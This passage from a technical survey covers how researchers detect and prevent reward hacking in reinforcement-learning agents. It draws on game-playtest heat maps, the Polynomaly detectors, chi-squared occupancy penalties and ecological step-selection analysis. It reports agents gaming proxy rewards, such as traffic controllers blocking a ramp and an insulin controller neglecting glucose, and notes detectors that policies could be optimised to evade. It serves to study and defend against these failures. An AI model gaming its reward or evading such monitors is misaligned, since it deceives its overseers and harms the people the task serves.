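The missing collision mesh was close to an ideal case for a heat map because the loophole was at a single position in the level, which takes only two or three coordinates to describe. Many faults, however, have no location. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) planted 48 defects in a role-playing game to test language-model agents. The defect categories include wrong directions and quest logs that give away a twist, and a heat map would be little help in finding either.

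Bergdahl and colleagues also knew the intended route. Lu and colleagues used a whole city's navigation mesh as the reference and marked any position more than 3 metres from the mesh as unexpected. This revealed places where agents could climb a boundary wall and fall off the map. But it would probably have missed the shortcut through the wall in the Electronic Arts level. If there is walkable floor on both sides of a wall less than about 5 metres thick, every point inside the wall is within 3 metres of the mesh. To catch this kind of shortcut, an observer has to record moves as well as places, as in the boat race. Gordillo and colleagues recorded which points agents had travelled between in a graph, and found a corner where agents could climb a wall instead of taking the elevator.

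Finally, a person looked at the map and knew that walls should be solid. Automating this judgement is harder. *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA* (Celemin, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models that interpret images could spot objects passing through each other. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Flash, caught 82% of the faulty frames. But judging by its scores, it also flagged about 39% of randomly chosen normal frames and 61% of ambiguous ones, such as those with the character close to a wall. If one frame in a hundred were faulty, only about one flag in fifty would be correct.

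Maniar and Banatt got much better results by having agents report what they expected and what happened instead. GPT-6 Astra found 31 of the 48 planted defects, and none of its 67 reports proved false. However, the language model that judged the reports had the game's source code and a list of the planted defects, and an observer looking for an unknown loophole has no such list.

### New routes that are not exploits

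A permutation test can show that a change in behaviour is real, but not that it is bad. Maniar and Banatt told one agent to win their game through heroic conquest and another to avoid unnecessary conflict. The agents took different routes and finished different quests. A difference map would have flagged these differences even though both ways of winning were legitimate.

Retraining can cause the same false alarm. Of the 20 ordinary hockey runs, 9 ended with one strategy and 11 with the other, so two runs picked at random would differ in strategy about half the time, even though the game and training method were the same. A reference map should therefore include several training runs, ideally enough to show each common strategy.

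When a new route appears on the heat map, an observer can replay an episode and check whether the agent got past something that should have stopped it. This check works for a solid wall but not for a hockey shot. Fuchs and colleagues still needed people to decide which high-scoring strategies were exploits and which were good play.

One new training run is a weak check on a repair to the goalie. If the repair did nothing, and each run still had an 11 in 20 chance of producing the same shot, one run would miss the exploit 45% of the time, while five runs would all miss it about 2% of the time. Fuchs and colleagues recommend a more direct check, in which human testers repeat the old strategy against the repaired goalie.

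## Traffic and insulin controllers: comparing visits with a trusted policy

An observer looking at a heat map of a game level knows that walls should be solid. Many tasks have no such obvious rule, so the observer needs an example of acceptable behaviour to compare with the agent's.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained neural networks to drive a few cars among simulated human drivers where an on-ramp joins a highway. They wanted short journeys but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, which can raise the average speed. In a hypothetical example, twenty highway cars and one ramp car all travel at 15 metres per second. If the ramp car stops and the others speed up to 18, the average rises to 17.1,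 although the ramp car never arrives. The switch from merging to blocking was sudden, so someone extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a similar failure in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, a controller read the patient's last four hours of glucose levels and insulin doses and chose the next dose. The true reward measured the patient's health, but the proxy put more weight on the cost of insulin. A controller trained on the proxy saved money on insulin but let glucose move far outside the healthy range.

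Pan and colleagues had used the same simulator with the aims reversed. Their proxy was health, and their true reward was the cost to a patient who couldn't afford the safest treatment. A glucose map alone can't show which controller is gaming its reward, because that depends on what the designers wanted.

Brief stops on a ramp and brief rises in glucose after a meal are normal, but these controllers spend far more time in such states than a human driver or a conventional insulin controller would.

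### Detectors that compared actions

Pan and colleagues built Polynomaly, an early benchmark for this kind of comparison. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward.

The paper's own detectors ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities that it and the trusted policy gave to each action in the current state. They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, two standard measures of how far apart probability distributions are, and took either its average or its range over the run. The scores below give the chance that a detector ranked a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

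| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
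| COVID-19 restrictions, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector did well on every task. On the task that produced the blocked ramp (third row), both averages performed close to chance. The range did better, perhaps because averaging over the whole run can hide a few very unusual decisions.

The samples were also tiny. The COVID-19 task has only 42 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so 88.1% means 37 correct rankings. Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. On the first task, all three detectors had a best F-1 score of 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

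A more basic weakness of these detectors is that they check what the trusted policy would do in the states the unknown policy has reached, but not whether the trusted policy would have reached those states. Comparing the two policies' visits includes this information.

### Proxies that work only where the trusted policy goes

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds are associated with shorter journeys. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward across the state-action pairs that a trusted policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

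For traffic, the trusted policy was a network that imitated a standard model of human driving, and for insulin it imitated a conventional controller. In both tasks, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the trusted policy, but the correlation broke down once training on the proxy led the agent to states that the trusted policy rarely visited. Pan and colleagues instead measured the correlation in runs of their proxy-trained agents and found that it was negative in the on-ramp task.

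The definition leads to a lower bound on the true reward. Measure each reward's gain over the trusted policy in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure μ is from the trusted policy's, μ₀:

χ² = Σ μ(s,a)²/μ₀(s,a) − 1

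It is 0 when the two are identical.

To derive the bound, we scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. This leaves the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the trusted policy, this remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². When another policy spends its time in different states, the remainder's mean can change by at most its standard deviation times √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the proxy has risen by more than that, the true reward must have risen too.

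The bound assumes shared support, meaning that the new policy visits only state-action pairs that the trusted policy also visits. A correlation measured on the trusted policy's visits gives no information about other pairs. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the true reward for those pairs could be arbitrarily bad. It could also be good, but the bound can't certify an improvement that depends on visiting them.

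### Chi-squared and KL divergence

The more familiar measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, Σ μ ln(μ/μ₀), which has units called nats. The two measures treat rare states very differently. Suppose the trusted policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 20% there, while the rest of their time is divided in the same proportions. Then

χ² = 0.20²/0.01 + 0.80²/0.99 − 1 = 3.65

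KL = 0.20 ln(0.20/0.01) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.99) = 0.43 nats

If the trusted policy had spent only 0.01% of its time there, χ² would rise roughly 110-fold to about 400, while KL would only triple to 1.34. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² partly because it penalises moves into unfamiliar states so heavily.

In the same example, if r is 0.8, the term subtracted from the proxy gain is 0.6 × √3.65 = 1.15. A proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations therefore guarantees a true gain of at least (1.5 − 1.15)/0.8 = 0.44. With a proxy gain of 1, the bound is −0.18, so the true reward may have risen or fallen.

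Liu and colleagues consider this guarantee weak against the worst case. They train the policy against the least favourable true reward that fits the correlation. They also derive a slightly tighter bound, which is 0.49 here instead of 0.44. Their policies had better worst-case returns across their test environments, but their method optimises for worst-case return.

Like the Bhattacharyya coefficient, χ² can stay small even when visits to a rare, dangerous state increase sharply. If visits to a deadly state rise from one step in 10,000 to one in 1,000, χ² is only 0.008, although the ratio μ/μ₀ for that state is 10.

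### Small differences in action

When training chatbots, developers usually subtract a KL penalty for differences between the model's choice of response and an earlier model's. This penalises differences in actions rather than in the states visited, so in tasks with many steps it can miss large differences in where a policy ends up.

A controller might, at any step, slip into a state it can't leave. If the trusted policy slips with probability 0.01% per step, its chance of slipping within 100 steps is about 1%. For a new policy that slips with probability 1% per step, the chance is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The two policies' action probabilities differ by less than one percentage point in any state, and the KL divergence between them averages about 0.02 nats per step. The KL divergence between the policies' shares of time in each state is much larger, at about 1.3 nats. If both policies act alike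 after a slip, comparing their actions from then on shows no further difference, even though the new policy is in a state the trusted one rarely reaches.

The insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day, so small differences in dose can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the trusted one but produces very different glucose levels. They also prove that penalising differences in actions offers no general guarantee. For any penalty in a broad class that includes KL divergence, they can construct an environment where a policy scores better than the trusted one on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

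### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

Computing χ² requires the density ratio μ/μ₀, which is how many times as often the new policy visits a state-action pair as the trusted policy does. Dividing the new policy's kernel map by the trusted policy's gives unreliable estimates of this ratio where the trusted policy's density is close to zero, because a small error in that density produces a huge error in the ratio. The insulin controller's input also contains 96 numbers, far too many for a kernel map.

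A classifier, also called a discriminator, removes the need for two separate maps. The observer collects equal numbers of visits from both policies and trains a network to predict which policy each visit came from. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) explain in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* that, for any state-action pair, the ideal classifier gives the new policy a probability of μ/(μ + μ₀), so the odds are exactly μ/μ₀. In the example above, 1,000 visits from each policy would include about 200 visits to the state by the new policy and 10 by the trusted one. The classifier should therefore give the new policy a probability of 200/210, or 95%, in that state, which is odds of 20 to 1. Tsao and colleagues use the method to compare a robot's successful and failed attempts, and reward the robot for states that are more common in the successes.

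Laidlaw and colleagues use the ratio to change the reward during training:

adjusted reward = proxy reward − (λ/√χ²) × μ/μ₀

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They run both policies, train the classifier on the visits, update the policy on the adjusted reward, and repeat, because each update changes the ratio. In the insulin simulator, the classifier's estimates were close to the exact values.

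However, the estimates can become extremely large, and training crashed unless the researchers capped the penalty. They also excluded the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating χ². This exclusion is sensible for stable training but risky for monitoring, because if a policy spent 0.5% of its time in a hazard that the trusted policy almost never entered, those visits could be the ones excluded.

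### What the penalties achieved

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and insulin rewards in thousands. For each kind of penalty, it shows the version that did best.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy only | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
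| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Tomato Watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the insulin task, the action penalty prevented the disaster but produced a controller no better than the trusted one. The occupancy penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the trusted policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Its advantage over the action penalty was much smaller in traffic, where both worked well. In the pandemic task, even the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

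Results also depended on whether the map included actions as well as states. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, barely better than the trusted policy, while a penalty on states and actions together scored −1.15. In the pandemic task, the penalty on states alone did better.

These results are probably optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. The theory gives a recommended strength of λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy, but r also depends on the true reward. In the insulin task, the best penalty beat the trusted policy at only three of the seven strengths they tried.

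At the highest of the seven strengths, the score was −113.3, well below the trusted policy's. At that strength λ equals σ, which is at least as large as the recommended value for any r, so the bound should have prevented this result. The experiment must have departed from the theory, perhaps because the classifier's estimates were inaccurate or training was incomplete.

### Chatbots that answer once

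Defenders of action penalties can point to their long record in training chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues reply that, for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same. The state is the prompt, which comes from a fixed dataset whatever the model does, and the action is the whole response. The chance of the prompt therefore cancels out of the density ratio:

μ(s,a)/μ₀(s,a) = π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)

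where π(a|s) is the probability that the model gives response a to prompt s, and π₀ is the trusted model.

For KL, the two still coincide if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They generally differ once a model uses tools or holds a longer conversation, because its actions then affect what it sees next.

The choice between chi-squared and KL penalties still matters when a model gives a single answer. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a small language model with a weak reward model and used a larger reward model as the true reward. The model scored 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty, and 9.16 with no penalty, compared with 16.37 before this training. GPT-4o mini also compared the trained models' responses with the original model's. All five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time,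 while the KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%. The researchers attribute the lowest result to reward hacking.

### Prevention is not detection

These results are evidence that penalising changes in visits can prevent reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test whether the density ratio can identify a policy that is already gaming its reward, and a measure that works well as a training penalty could still be unreliable for detection.

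The main difficulty is that improving a policy also changes how often it visits each state. The best insulin controller also moved away from the trusted policy and earned more true reward as a result. A detector that flagged every large density ratio would flag both that controller and the harmful one.

The lower bound offers a more limited test. If an observer has a defensible estimate of r and the bound is above zero, the new policy has improved on the trusted one. A negative bound is inconclusive, so the test can't show that the new policy is worse.

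The classifier could also help an observer choose which visits to review. The observer could train it on half the episodes from each policy and test it on the rest. If it can't tell the held-out visits apart, the test provides no evidence of a shift. Otherwise, the observer could replay the visits with the highest ratios. In the traffic task, these would probably include many with cars standing still on the ramp. The observer wouldn't need to know about ramp-blocking beforehand, but would still have to recognise it as a fault.

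Pan and colleagues suggest including such detectors in the training objective, but warn that the policy would then be optimised against them, so the detectors would have to remain accurate under that optimisation.

### How researchers decide what counts as hacking

A detector's score is reliable only if the labels used to compute it are. In Polynomaly, one author labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with that of other policies, and the benchmark excluded ambiguous policies. Excluding these probably made the task easier than real monitoring, where a detector also has to judge borderline policies.

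*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) is a larger study, with 15,247 training episodes and six detectors. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and agreed closely. For the other 13,091, the researchers counted an episode as hacking if at least three of their own detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and calculate accuracy only from the experts' labels. The rule also misses cases, because it counts an episode as clean when only one or two detectors flag it. This happened in 18.3% of the machine-labelled episodes, and the researchers found that these were often subtle or emerging forms of hacking.

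Of the episodes they reviewed, experts labelled 21.3% as hacking. The detectors caught 81.7% of these, and 78.4% of their flags were correct, which implies that they wrongly flagged about 6% of clean episodes. If only 1% of episodes involved hacking and the error rates stayed the same, about 12% of flags would be correct.

Two of the six detectors also compare the proxy with the true reward. They can help with testing in a simulator, but not with a deployed system whose true reward nobody can measure. The detector that comes closest to comparing behaviour looks for unusual sequences of three actions and does not record where the agent went.

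Newer work avoids some of these problems by using tests where the correct answer is known in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds known loopholes to text games, so that software can check with certainty whether a model used one. *IR³* (2026) tries to reconstruct the reward that caused a language model to move away from a baseline policy. It tests the reconstruction on models trained with a known reward. Labels from such tests are more reliable, but a planted loophole may be easier to find than one the designers overlooked.

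### When the trusted policy is a poor guide

Every comparison in this section depends on the trusted policy. If that policy is mediocre, a new policy can exploit a loophole and still not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because it earns slightly more true reward than the trusted one. If the best behaviour is very different from the trusted policy's, a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking may also prevent improvement.

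In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare a new policy with the trusted policy without requiring the new one to stay close to it. They train the new policy on the proxy, ask people to choose between its runs and the trusted policy's, use the answers to learn a correction to add to the proxy, and repeat the cycle. If the proxy already ranked two runs correctly, the method tries to leave their rewards unchanged; otherwise, it tends to lower the reward for the run that people disliked. In the traffic task, if people preferred runs in which cars merge, the correction would reduce the reward for blocking the ramp.

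With this method, people judge which differences are bad, which a density ratio cannot do. The method outperformed training with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties when the trusted policy was weak, and it still matched or beat the alternatives when the trusted policy was a randomly initialised network. However, the researchers simulated people's preferences from the true reward, and real people might not notice a subtle fault in a long trajectory. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward made performance worse again.

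*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a method that needs some trusted data but no trusted policy. When the agent has a surprising experience, the method simulates a short period of further training with that experience and another without it. It scores both resulting policies using the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Across four grid worlds and three simulated-robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

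The agent's first estimate of reward has to come from experience that contains no reward hacking. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this experience in versions with the loophole removed, such as a tomato garden without the bucket, so they had to know the loophole beforehand. For the robot tasks, they could use records of random movement, because it was unlikely to trigger the exploit.

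## A simulated forager: step-selection analysis of an agent's choices

An agent may spend little time near a hazard because it steers away, or because its route rarely passes there. Visitation maps and density ratios can't separate these explanations, because they record only where the agent went, not where else it could have gone. Ecologists separate them by comparing each move an animal made with others it could have made from the same place, and estimating which features of the surroundings made a move more or less likely.

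In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used a method close to this one to study simulated foragers. They examined the agents' behaviour in detail because reward curves show little about how an agent solves a task.

### ForageWorld

The agents had to survive in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid in which an agent sees only the 9-by-11 block of cells around it. Cows provide food, but eating them depletes a patch for a while, so the agent has to leave and return later. Lakes never run dry. Predators sometimes appear near food patches and chase the agent when they have a clear view of it.

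At each step the agent earns 0.5 points if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. There is no separate penalty for meeting a predator. Predators affect the reward only because injuries lower the agent's health and death ends the episode, so the agent has to learn that they are worth avoiding.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents with a built-in memory for 3 billion steps and tracked the entropy of their positions, the measure applied earlier to the boat race, along with distance travelled, exposure to predators and other statistics. Early in training, the agents stayed almost still near their starting point. After about 20,000 updates, a little under halfway through, several of the measures changed abruptly and the agents began to travel much farther. (The default settings also schedule the removal of network connections at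 20,000 updates, which may have contributed.)

As in the arena with the mice, covering more ground does not indicate greater caution. A map of positions would not help much either, because the software generates a new arena for every episode, so safe and dangerous places would overlap if the episodes were pooled.

### Which patches the agents went back to

To find out why an agent returned to one food patch rather than another, Simmons-Edler and colleagues went back 50 steps from each meal and used logistic regression to predict which patch the agent had chosen from features of its history with each patch. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds of a choice by e to the power of that feature's coefficient.

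| Feature of the patch | Coefficient | Change in odds per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Time since last visit | −0.598 | −45% |
| Cows seen there | 0.531 | +70% |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its own position | 0.095 | +10% |
| Rate of predator encounters | −0.093 | −9% |
| Rate of eating there | −0.080 | −8% |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | −6% |
| Rate of drinking there | 0.007 | about 1%, not significant |

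The standard errors suggest that the researchers scaled each feature to have a standard deviation of 1. If so, an increase of one standard deviation in a patch's rate of predator encounters was associated with 9% lower odds of a visit, which would turn a 50% chance into about 48%. The effect is statistically clear (p = 0.001) but small compared with the attraction of food. An increase of one standard deviation in cows would have offset an increase of nearly six standard deviations in predator encounters.

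Even this modest avoidance may not be real, because the researchers identified each choice by the meal that followed it. If an agent set out for a dangerous patch and a predator killed it or drove it off before it ate, that choice is missing from the data. The remaining choices would then favour safe patches even if the agent ignored danger when deciding where to go.

The regression also leaves out distance. Recently visited patches are usually nearby, so distance may explain some of the large effect of recency. And the regression pools patches from all decisions into one comparison, so it treats a patch where the agent has met two predators the same whether it is the safest or the most dangerous patch the agent knows at the time.

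### Used and available steps

The older of the ecologists' two methods has a similar problem. As Florko and colleagues explain, a resource-selection function compares the places an animal used with places drawn at random from its whole home range. It gives each place a weight

w(x) = exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where the x's are features of the place, such as food density, and the β's are selection coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the animal used places with more of that feature more often than their availability would predict. But the method treats the whole range as within reach at all times. An early ForageWorld agent that sat near its starting point would appear to avoid every feature that was common elsewhere, including predators it had never met.

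A step-selection function limits the comparison to places the animal could reach in one step. The probability of moving to place i is

P(i) = φᵢ exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ φⱼ exp(β·xⱼ)

Here β·xᵢ is the same weighted sum of features as before, and the sum in the denominator covers all the places within reach. The movement kernel φ describes how the animal would move if the ground were the same everywhere. For example, most animals take short steps more often than long ones and tend to keep going in the same direction.

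To estimate β, the researcher groups each step the animal took (the used step) with alternatives from the same moment (the available steps). Multiplying P over all the used steps gives the probability of the whole track, and the researcher chooses the β that maximizes it. This method, conditional logistic regression, compares each used step only with its own alternatives.

An animal can move to infinitely many points, so researchers usually approximate the denominator with a random sample of steps. In *Understanding step selection analysis through numerical integration*, Michelot, Klappstein and colleagues (2023) note that published studies have used from 2 to 200 random steps for each observed step, and recommend adding more until the estimates stabilize. An agent on a grid has only a few possible moves, so an observer can list them all and calculate the denominator exactly.

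### Four moves, one beside a hazard

As an illustration, take an agent that can move in four directions, with one of the four cells beside a hazard. The observer scores that cell 1 and the others 0, and the movement kernel treats all four directions equally. With a coefficient of −1.5, the chance of the hazard-side move is

P = e^(−1.5) / (3 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.223/3.223 = 6.9%

An agent with a coefficient of −0.2 would make the move 21.4% of the time, and an indifferent agent, with a coefficient of 0, would make it 25% of the time.

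An observer can also estimate the coefficient from the agent's behavior. If the agent takes the hazard-side move in 69 of 1,000 such choices, the estimate is ln(3 × 0.069/0.931) = −1.5, with a standard error of about 0.12.

The coefficient describes single choices and doesn't convert directly into long-run time. Michelot, Blackwell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Inference in MCMC step selection models* that a step-selection coefficient measures local preference, and that it matches a resource-selection coefficient only in the limiting case where the animal could reach any point in the region at every step. On a large open grid, the agent with a coefficient of −1.5 would spend about 22% as much time in a lone hazard-side cell as in an ordinary cell far away, but only 5% as much in a cell in the middle of a wide hazardous zone. The second figure is lower because at the edge of the zone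 the agent is more likely to turn back than to go further in.

### Estimating movement and selection together

The movement kernel matters because agents have movement habits unrelated to hazards. Suppose the same agent is, hazards aside, twice as likely to go straight on as to take any other given direction, and the hazard-side cell lies straight ahead. It then moves there with a probability of 13% instead of 6.9%. An observer who ignored the habit would estimate a coefficient of −0.8 and conclude that the agent was much less cautious than it is.

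Early step-selection studies estimated the kernel from the animal's observed steps, then estimated selection. But the observed steps already reflect selection, which biases the kernel estimate. An animal in a landscape full of obstacles takes short steps partly because long ones would end somewhere it doesn't want to be. Avgar, Potts and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated step selection analysis*, avoid this bias by estimating the kernel and selection together. They draw the available steps from a rough guess at the kernel, then include step length and direction in the regression alongside landscape features. The fitted coefficients for length and direction correct the guess.

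Suppose a robot's recorded steps average 2 metres, and the observer draws available steps from an exponential distribution with that mean. If the regression gives step length a coefficient of 0.1, the corrected mean is 1/(1/2 − 0.1) = 2.5 metres, which is how far the robot would typically go in one step on open ground.

The integrated version can also show whether surroundings change how an agent moves. African wild dogs, for instance, travel more slowly and less directly through flooded ground. A warehouse robot might keep to its usual route near people but slow down. A regression that included the product of step length and closeness to people could detect this caution.

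### Following the coefficient through training

A coefficient can change during training even when the time spent near a hazard doesn't. In this invented comparison, the later version of an agent has found a route that passes the hazard less often.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with a hazard-side move available, per 10,000 steps | 400 | 129 |
| Coefficient | −1.5 | −0.2 |
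| Chance of taking the hazard-side move | 6.9% | 21.4% |
| Hazard-side steps per 10,000 | 28 | 28 |

A visitation map would show both versions spending 0.28% of their time beside the hazard. But the later version is three times as likely to step beside it when it has the opportunity. In a building with as many of these opportunities as the earlier route had, 0.86% of its steps would be beside the hazard.

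In a case this simple, an observer could find the drift by counting hazard-side moves per opportunity. The regression becomes useful when the number of open moves varies, or when some cells also contain food. It also suits environments like ForageWorld, where the layout keeps changing but "beside a predator" means the same thing in every arena. Simmons-Edler and colleagues logged their agents about 22 times during training, so an observer could plot such a coefficient for each time.

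With 1,000 relevant choices at each checkpoint, a change from −1.5 to −0.2 would be unmistakable, but one from −1.5 to −1.2 could still be due to chance.

### A change in preference or a change in randomness

Many learning agents choose their actions with a softmax rule,

P(a) = exp(zₐ/τ) / Σ_b exp(z_b/τ)

where zₐ is the score the network gives to action a, and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. This is the step-selection formula with a flat movement kernel. If being beside a hazard changes an action's score by some fixed amount, the step-selection coefficient is that amount divided by τ.

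An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't tell a change in preference from a change in randomness. A score penalty of 0.75 gives a coefficient of −1.5 when τ is 0.5 and −0.2 when τ is 3.75. The entire drift in the table could come from a noisier policy whose scores had not changed.

During training, the opposite error is more likely, because policies usually become less random as they learn, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues observed in ForageWorld. If the temperature halves and the agent's preferences stay the same, every coefficient doubles and the agent appears more cautious. If the score penalty for the hazard also halves, the hazard coefficient doesn't change, and an observer would miss the loss of caution.

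Dividing one coefficient by another cancels the temperature. In the regression of patch visits, the predator coefficient divided by the cow coefficient is −0.17. If this ratio moved toward zero over training, the agent would be accepting more danger for the same amount of food, whatever its temperature. The undivided coefficient still matters because the agent's chance of stepping beside a hazard depends on it. A robot at a ledge is in the same danger whether it drifted there through random error or because it had stopped avoiding the ledge.

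After training, some agents always take the highest-scoring action, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. If such an agent never takes the hazard-side move, no finite coefficient fits best, and the software will report a huge negative number or fail. The observer can still set an upper limit on the coefficient. If the agent makes no hazard-side moves in 1,000 independent choices, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, which corresponds to a coefficient below about −4.7.

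An observer with access to the network can skip this estimation and read the probability of each move directly. A step-selection analysis assumes that a weighted sum of a few named features comes close to the network's scores. The softmax form itself is not restrictive, because it can represent any policy that gives every move some chance.

### Time steps, walls, hunger and food

The coefficients depend on the time between recorded positions. Avgar and colleagues say that their inferences hold only for the interval and map resolution of the data. For example, a robot crossing a narrow bridge over a drop might move away from the edge at every step, which would give a negative coefficient for closeness to the drop. But if the robot also prefers the bridge to a longer, safer route, an analysis of positions 50 steps apart could give a positive coefficient. Both results are correct, and predicting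 whether the robot will fall requires both.

The choice of interval also affects how much evidence the data provide. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could use an agent's internal activity to predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance, so a single decision about where to go may determine dozens of moves. Counting each of those moves as a separate choice would overstate the certainty of the results. When Florko and colleagues analysed their ringed seal's track, the seal seemed to prefer areas with diverse prey, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the correlation between successive positions.

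Mistakes about which moves were available can be just as misleading. Suppose walls block two of the three safe moves in the four-move example, but the observer counts them as available. An indifferent agent would take the hazard-side move half the time, and the observer would calculate a coefficient of ln 3, or about 1.1, which looks like a strong attraction to danger. An agent with a true coefficient of −1.5 would appear to have one of −0.4. The analysis should leave out steps on which the agent can't move. ForageWorld's expert agents spent about 26% of their steps asleep, and treating these as decisions to stay put would misrepresent the places where they slept.

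A single coefficient can also average over different conditions. Forrest, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive movement ecology using spatial simulations*, analysed a water buffalo that favoured greener vegetation in the middle of the day and avoided it at other times. A model with one fixed coefficient could not separate the two preferences. Hunger could cause the same problem when modelling a forager. If an agent ignores a hazard when hungry (a coefficient of 0), has a coefficient of −1.5 otherwise, and is hungry in half its choices, the pooled estimate is about −0.56, which describes neither condition. A later version that found food more easily would be hungry less often, so its pooled coefficient would become more negative even if its response to the hazard in each condition had not changed.

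Hunger is the same for every move available at a given moment, so on its own it cancels out of the step-selection formula. The observer has to multiply it by a feature that differs between moves, such as closeness to the hazard.

The most serious errors come from features the observer leaves out. In ForageWorld, predators tend to appear near food. If food adds 2 to a move's score and a predator subtracts 1.5, a cell with both scores a net 0.5, and an agent with one such cell among four would choose it 35% of the time. An observer who logged predators but not food would conclude that the agent was attracted to predators. Logging both would solve the problem only if some cells had one without the other. Simmons-Edler and colleagues checked that the features in their regression did not overlap too much, but that check can't reveal a missing feature.

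### Inverse reinforcement learning

A step-selection coefficient combines the immediate penalty for a step with the value of the place it leads to. Researchers can try to separate the two with inverse reinforcement learning, which means looking for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be nearly optimal, taking future rewards into account.

Suppose a hazard-side move carries a penalty of 1.5 points but leads to food worth 4 points two steps later, while the safe route takes six steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the hazardous route is worth 4 × 0.9² − 1.5 = 1.74 and the safe one 4 × 0.9⁶ = 2.13. A softmax agent with a temperature of 1 that chose moves by these values would show a coefficient of only about −0.39 for the hazard-side move. An observer might infer that the hazard penalty was small. Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle recover the penalty of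 1.5, and so predict that the agent would keep well away from the hazard if someone moved the food.

To infer an agent's reward from its choices, the researcher needs a model of how actions change the world and has to assume that the agent plans competently. Under that assumption, the researcher would wrongly infer that the small language models that apparently mistook the water for the goal in Island Navigation were rewarded for entering it. Different rewards can also explain the same behaviour equally well. Adding a potential-based reward of the kind described for the boat race changes the reward at almost every step but leaves the best policy unchanged, so the researcher could not detect it by observing the agent.

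Cobb, Markham and Roberts (2017), in *Learning from lions*, applied a related method to the GPS tracks of lions in Zimbabwe. They treated each change in an animal's velocity as a pull from a hidden utility surface, and used the pulls to map the places that attracted or repelled it. In a simulation with four agents and two known attractors, the method found both. It needs no list of features, so it might reveal an attraction that nobody had thought to log, such as the lagoon in CoastRunners. However, it assumes that an agent always moves toward higher utility, so a detour around a wall could look like an attraction to the corner where the agent turns.

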